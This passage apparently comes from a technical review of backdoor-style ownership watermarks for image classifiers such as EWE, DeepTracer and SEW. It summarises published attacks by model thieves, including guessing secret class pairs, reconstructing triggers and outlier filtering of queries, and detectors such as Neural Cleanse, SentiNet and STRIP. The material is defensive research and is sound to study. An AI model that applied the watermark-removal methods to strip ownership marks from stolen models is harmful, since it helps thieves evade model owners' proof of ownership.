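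Only one later attack, by Xiao and colleagues, clearly succeeded against several methods. It nearly erased EWE and MEA-Defender from CIFAR-10 copies, but not the Class-Feature Watermark. DeepTracer might have the same weakness as MEA-Defender because its mosaics, like MEA-Defender's blends, consist of task images with a different label.

### When the thief guesses the classes

The choice of classes also matters because it is part of what the owner keeps secret. Jia and colleagues tested an attack in which the thief knows everything about an EWE watermark except its source and target classes. The thief guesses a pair and trains the copy to keep the two groups of inputs apart.

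| Dataset | Success without the attack | After a wrong guess | After a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41.62% | 30.14% | 0.08% |
| Fashion MNIST | 48.81% | 22.82% | 6.34% |

Guessing the correct pair practically removed the watermark. A wrong guess weakened it but left enough to support an ownership claim. Each guess requires training a new copy of the network, so trying all 90 pairs would take a lot of computation.

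DeepTracer depended less on keeping its source classes secret. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a copied CIFAR-10 model on mosaics with random labels. The watermark's success rate stayed above 40% when the thief did not know the source classes and fell to 27.10% when the thief did. Both rates are above their 20% threshold, and the unmarked model's rate was zero.

Choosing classes for EWE may therefore involve a trade-off. Using the two most similar classes can help the watermark survive an ordinary theft, but a thief with similar data can rank the class pairs in the same way and try the likeliest ones first. This ranking would not help the thief if the classes were chosen at random.

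## How easily the watermarks are detected

A thief may want to know whether a stolen model is watermarked, because an unmarked one is safe to sell. The thief may also search for the secret classes and trigger, or watch for the owner's queries.

### A target class that is too easy to reach

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for detecting backdoors planted by attackers, can also find a watermark. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to images from all the other classes. In an unmarked model, the patch usually has to be fairly large because it must outweigh everything else in the image. In a watermarked model, a small trigger already leads to the target class, so the patch for that class is unusually small.

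An anomaly index measures how unusual the size of a class's patch is, and an index above 2 counts as a detection. Suppose five classes need patches of 40, 44, 46, 50 and 12 pixels. The median is 44, and the sizes differ from it by 4, 0, 2, 6 and 32, so the median difference is 4. Multiplying this by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 5.9. The class with the 12-pixel patch then has an index of $32/5.9 \approx 5.4$, while no other class has an index much above 1.

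On Fashion MNIST, Jia and colleagues measured an average index of 8.84 for an ordinary watermark and 1.24 for EWE, their entangled watermark. The patch that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from an EWE copy also looked different from the real trigger.

They point out that Neural Cleanse expects a trigger to work on every class, whereas EWE marks only one class pair. But this cannot explain the gap between 1.24 and 8.84, because the ordinary watermark differed only in leaving out the entanglement term and so also marked a single class pair. Their other explanation, based on plots of the last hidden layer, fits better. Ordinary watermark training moved the source and target classes, bags and T-shirts, closer together, while EWE left the distances between the classes almost unchanged.

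### Does one class pair hide the watermark?

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, compared backdoors with one source class and backdoors with many. They trained 25 CIFAR-10 networks for each setting and tested four versions of Neural Cleanse and five of their own detector. For every class pair, their detector searches for a small change that turns one class into the other. The table shows how often each method reported a backdoor. In the first three rows, a detection counts only if Neural Cleanse also named the right target class, or if their detector named the right pair.

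| Networks tested | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise detector |
|---|---|---|
| One source class, four changed pixels | 36–56% | 92–100% |
| One source class, faint pattern over the whole image | 16–64% | 92% |
| Nine source classes, same faint pattern | 88–100% | 100% |
| No backdoor | 4–28% | 0% |

The second and third rows use the same pattern at the same strength, so they are good evidence that using a single source class helps hide a watermark from Neural Cleanse. A single source class gives little protection from the pairwise detector, whose main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. For ten classes it requires 90 searches, compared with 10 for Neural Cleanse, and for a hundred classes it requires 9,900, compared with 100.

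Xiang and colleagues built their detector to find changes too small to see, so it may work less well on a bright white square. It also starts from ordinary images of the task's own classes, so if a clothing classifier's trigger inputs are handwritten digits, none of the 90 pairs contains the real source class. Mosaics and blends cause a similar difficulty because the trigger combines images instead of slightly changing one.

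A backdoor with one source class sometimes affected other classes too. Xiang and colleagues used automobiles as the source class and trucks as the target. When they added the trigger to images from the other eight classes, many of the networks classified a large share of the images from some of those classes as trucks. They attribute this to similarity with the source class. In the digit example, a model that learns to classify a 3 with a square as a 5 might also classify an 8 with a square as a 5.

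This spill-over should help Neural Cleanse detect backdoors, since it needs a patch that works on nearly all the classes. But Neural Cleanse still missed most of the backdoors with one source, so spill-over to a few similar classes was evidently not enough. A strong white square might affect more classes than a faint pattern, which could be why the ordinary watermark of Jia and colleagues had such a high index despite its single class pair.

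Spill-over also makes it harder to tell which class the owner chose as the source. Whenever the pairwise detector identified the wrong source class, the trigger still worked on more than 88% of that class's images. This mistake may not matter to a thief who only wants to remove the watermark. An owner could probably reduce spill-over by adding the trigger to some images from other classes and keeping their true labels. Lv and colleagues trained MEA-Defender in a similar way, using true labels for other blends of the same two classes.

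### How much the secret class pair protects

Jia and colleagues tested an attack in which a thief knows everything about EWE except its class pair, which the thief must guess. A right guess nearly removed the watermark, while a wrong one only weakened it. On Speech Commands, the attack reduced watermark success to 16.81% on average, with large differences between runs. After a wrong guess, the owner could still prove copying with about 30 queries on the image datasets and nearly 100 on Speech Commands.

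A thief who guessed the wrong class still removed more than half of the watermark on Fashion MNIST. The thief used the real trigger, so training the copy to treat the square differently in the wrong class probably also weakened its response to the square in the right class.

With ten classes, a thief guessing at random would have to train about 45 copies on average to find the right pair. Jia and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of stealing a model. But if a detector reveals the target class, only nine pairs remain.

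A thief who knows the trigger may not have to train the extra copies. The thief could add the square to 50 ordinary images from each class, send them to the marked model and see which labels change. That takes 500 queries for ten classes. EWE's trigger position can depend on the class pair, but testing each of the 90 pairs separately would take only 4,500 queries. Extracting the model usually takes far more.

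The secret class pair has only ninety possibilities, or about 6.5 random bits. A 6-by-6 block of black and white pixels has 36 bits, so the trigger's pattern is much harder to guess than its classes. Keeping the pair secret therefore adds some protection while the trigger is unknown, but little once a thief has found the trigger.

### Triggers that nearly match

Many removal attacks do not need the owner's exact trigger. They reconstruct a pattern that also produces the secret answer, then train the model to ignore that pattern. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, call such a pattern an approximate key. They define "specificity" as how narrowly a model responds to the exact trigger, and argue that a narrower response leaves fewer approximate keys to find.

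To measure specificity, they add random noise to the trigger until the target class is no more likely than its closest rival. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, they start at zero and repeatedly update

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \eta\,\Big(p_t - \max_{j \neq t} p_j\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class, $p_j$ is that of another class and $\eta$ is the step size. For example, with a step size of 0.1 and probabilities of 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for its closest rival, $\sigma$ rises by 0.085. It stops rising when the two probabilities are equal. The final value is the specificity score, and a lower score means a narrower response.

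The owner lowers the score by training the model on two versions of each trigger image. In the digit example, a 3 with the exact square gets the label 5, while a 3 with a noisy version of the square keeps the label 3. When Qiu and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.01, the two versions were so similar that the marked model gave the secret label to only 53% of the trigger images. At 1.0, the score stayed high (0.2134) because the noisy patterns were too different to teach the model much about near matches. SEW therefore adjusts the noise during training to match the amount the model tolerates on ordinary images.

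On CIFAR-10, this lowered the score from 0.3569 to 0.0364. The model still gave the secret label to every trigger image, and its accuracy fell only from 93.03% to 92.79%. The trigger was a 6-by-6 colour patch with 108 values. If each value tolerates about a tenth as much noise, the volume of matching patterns around the original shrinks by a factor of about $10^{107}$.

Qiu and colleagues then tried three attacks that reconstruct a trigger and train the model to forget it. The table gives watermark success on CIFAR-10 after each attack.

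| Watermark | Specificity score | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patch without SEW | 0.3569 | 2.67% | 7.67% | 8.00% |
| Colour patch with SEW | 0.0364 | 98.67% | 97.67% | 98.33% |
| EWE | 0.3862 | 4.67% | 20.67% | 95.33% |
| Abstract images | 0.0663 | 14.67% | 76.33% | 97.00% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.1138 | 88.67% | 62.67% | 97.67% |
| Faint noise, different for each image | 0.0371 | 4.33% | 79.00% | 85.67% |

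The first two rows use the same kind of trigger, so the noisy training images probably explain SEW's resistance. The score alone does not predict survival, though. The watermark with different noise for each image scored almost as low as SEW, yet Dehydra nearly erased it. Exponential weighting survived the same attack with a score three times as high.

SEW also made detection harder. When Qiu and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to a model trained with SEW, the reconstructed patches looked much like those from an unmarked model. The trigger in that model tolerated less noise than ordinary images did (0.0364 versus 0.0653). A search for an easy way to make the model predict the target class is therefore more likely to find that class's natural features than the trigger.

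EWE had the broadest response of the ten existing watermarks tested on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This suggests that surviving extraction conflicts with hiding the trigger, because entanglement ties the watermark to activations that many inputs share. A very narrow response could also be harder to pass on to an extracted copy, since ordinary queries would rarely come near it. Qiu and colleagues did not test extraction, reasoning that a thief with enough data and computing power for it would rather train an independent model.

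### Triggers in other positions

Adding noise to a patch tests patterns close to the original but not patterns elsewhere in the image. To find those, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, watermarked a CIFAR-10 model using a white 3-by-3 square in the lower right corner of the image and generated 1,000 candidate triggers from random starting points. Many of the patterns far from the corner activated the watermark more strongly than the square did.

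Keeping the trigger's position secret protects the watermark less than the number of possible positions suggests, because a thief does not have to find the corner the owner chose if a pattern in the middle of the image also works.

Ya and colleagues reduced this effect during training by repeatedly searching for the most effective trigger that had little overlap with the original square, then training the model to give images with that trigger their true labels. They measured the result with the chamfer distance, which depends on how far the pixels of one trigger lie from the nearest pixels of the other, and with the share of effective triggers that overlapped the original closely enough.

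| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Watermark success | Chamfer distance | Triggers with enough overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.73% | 97.39% | 3,979 | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 78.33% | 93.68% | 23 | 100% |
| German traffic signs, ordinary | 97.57% | 94.52% | 218 | 87.2% |
| German traffic signs, limited | 93.89% | 90.17% | 24 | 100% |

The method worked, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, which would be unacceptable in a model for sale. Ya and colleagues needed models with a known trigger location to test methods that explain predictions, not to sell. A 5-by-5 square reduced the drop, giving an accuracy of 87.81%, and all the effective triggers still overlapped it closely enough.

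SEW reduced accuracy much less, but its noisy images keep the patch in the same place. An owner could try combining them with correctly labeled images that have the patch in other positions.

### Unusual activations

A thief who runs a stolen model as a service can inspect each query before answering it. Jia and colleagues simulated this by applying two standard outlier detectors to the last hidden layer's activations. Local outlier factor flags an input that is much farther from its neighbours than they are from one another. Isolation forest repeatedly divides the data at random and flags inputs that end up alone after a few divisions. Both detectors worked better on the hidden layers than on the images.

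Yang and colleagues used the same two detectors on DeepTracer, whose trigger inputs are mosaics of four task classes. The table gives the share of watermark inputs that each detector flagged. Where the last column has two figures, the first is for local outlier factor and the second for isolation forest.

| Model tested | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
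| EWE copy, Fashion MNIST | 99.93% | 92.82% | Accuracy loss of 7.00 and 8.64 points |
| DeepTracer copy, Fashion MNIST | 16.10% | 6.10% | 0.13% and 0.19% flagged |
| DeepTracer marked model, Fashion MNIST | 37.12% | 6.55% | 0.20% and 0.24% flagged |
| DeepTracer marked model, CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 0.02% | 0.30% and 0.83% flagged |

If the thief flagged nearly every EWE query and answered it at random, the owner would see a success rate close to chance. The thief would lose 7 points of accuracy, which Jia and colleagues consider a sharp drop, but a thief who expects a test soon might accept that for a while.

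These figures exaggerate DeepTracer's advantage, because the detectors had very different settings. In the EWE test, the accuracy loss of 7 to 9 points means the detectors flagged roughly 8% to 11% of ordinary images, compared with less than 1% in the DeepTracer tests. A detector that flags more inputs will also catch more of the owner's queries. In the marked Fashion MNIST model, local outlier factor flagged mosaics about 185 times as often as ordinary images, so it could clearly distinguish many of the mosaics. A fair comparison would set the detectors to flag the same share of ordinary images for both watermarks.

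The CIFAR-10 result for isolation forest is more convincing. The detector flagged a smaller share of mosaics than of ordinary images, so a stricter setting would mostly hurt ordinary users. DeepTracer's training pulls the mosaics towards the centre of the target class, which may make them look more typical than many real images.

### Finding the trigger within an image

A thief can also look for the part of the image that decides the prediction by using a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributes. The highest scores should follow the strokes of an ordinary 3, but they should be on the white square if the square makes the model classify a 3 as a 5.

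*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a detector of this kind called SentiNet. It cuts out the suspicious region and pastes it into ordinary images. If the network then classifies many of them differently, the region probably contains a trigger. On one dataset, SentiNet detected 85% of trigger inputs and correctly passed 85% of ordinary ones. On another, both rates were 99%. SentiNet tripled the time needed to answer a query.

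Guo and colleagues note that SentiNet relies on the trigger working for any source class. A watermark with one class pair could escape detection, because pasting the square into an image of a 7 or a 9 should not change the prediction. Spill-over weakens this protection, since the square may also work on classes that resemble the source.

How well a saliency map reveals the trigger depends heavily on the method used. Ya and colleagues tested several methods on their marked models by comparing the trigger's pixels with an equal number of the most salient pixels. They divided the number of pixels the two sets share by the number of distinct pixels in the two sets combined. For example, if six of the nine most salient pixels belong to a nine-pixel trigger, the sets share six pixels out of twelve, and the score is $6/12 = 0.5$. The table shows the scores for square triggers on CIFAR-10.

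| Saliency method | Trigger in the corner | Trigger at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (fits a simple model to how changes in the image affect the prediction) | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Occlusion (covers one part at a time) | 0.885 | 0.928 |
| Gradient of the prediction | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Grad-CAM (uses the last convolutional layer) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

LIME found the trigger almost perfectly in either position, so moving a square out of the corner does not hide it from a good saliency method. Grad-CAM failed completely, which is surprising because SentiNet relies on it. Its heatmap has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, which is much lower than the image's and may be too coarse for such a small trigger. A blend or a mosaic has no separate patch to cut out, so this kind of search should be less useful against MEA-Defender or DeepTracer.

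### Changing the queries before answering

STRIP, another detector that Guo and colleagues describe, needs only the model's predictions. It blends each incoming image with many ordinary ones. An ordinary image's predictions should vary from blend to blend, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. In the tests they list, STRIP detected 96% to 100% of trigger inputs and took more than six times as long as the original model. A watermark that uses one class pair might be harder to catch, because blending a 3 with other digits hides the source class that the trigger depends on.

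A thief could also alter every query without trying to identify the owner's. When Yang and colleagues altered the inputs to marked DeepTracer models, the lowest watermark success rates were 70.55% with blurring, 64.15% with added noise and 99.95% with fewer brightness levels. Strong cropping pushed the rate below their 20% threshold but also made the model useless for ordinary images.

SEW is more sensitive to noise because it responds only to a nearly exact trigger. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs, watermark success fell from 100% to 15%. Accuracy also fell, from 92.97% to 62.56%, so a thief who added this much noise would ruin their own service. An owner who expects milder noise can train SEW with noisier versions of the trigger, so that it responds to a slightly wider range of triggers.

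### Hidden information as a game

*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* treats the owner's secret as an advantage in a game. The owner embeds a watermark first. The thief then sees the marked model but not the trigger, and decides how many neurons to prune. Pruning more of them weakens the watermark but costs accuracy and effort. The model limits the watermark's success after pruning to

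$$\mathrm{WSR}_{after} \leq \mathrm{WSR}_{before}\, e^{-ak} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k$ is the share of neurons that the thief prunes, and $a$ measures how efficiently the pruning targets the watermark. A more complex trigger makes $a$ smaller because the right neurons are harder to find. The residue $\varepsilon$ is the part of the watermark that survives because the thief cannot reconstruct the trigger exactly.

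The experiment used a 5-by-5 square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. Pruning 5% of the neurons reduced watermark success from 90.39% to 85.04% and accuracy from 79.47% to 78.85%. The average fitted value of $a$ was 1.25, so if the same curve continued, the thief would have to prune about 55% of the neurons to halve the success rate. According to the model, the thief would do best to prune about 2% of the neurons, which lowered success by only about two points.

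The experiments offer little support for the study's conclusion that keeping the trigger secret protects the watermark. The residue is a modelling assumption, and its fitted values never exceeded 0.5%. Giving the thief one ordinary image per class barely changed the success rate, which was 86.16% with those images and 85.22% without any data. The study also contradicts itself about where to put the watermark, since its formula favours spreading it over many neurons but its conclusion recommends using few.

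A direct test would give the trigger to one thief but not another, then compare how much of the watermark each could remove. The guessing attack on EWE comes closer to this, because it compares right and wrong guesses when the attacker knows everything else.
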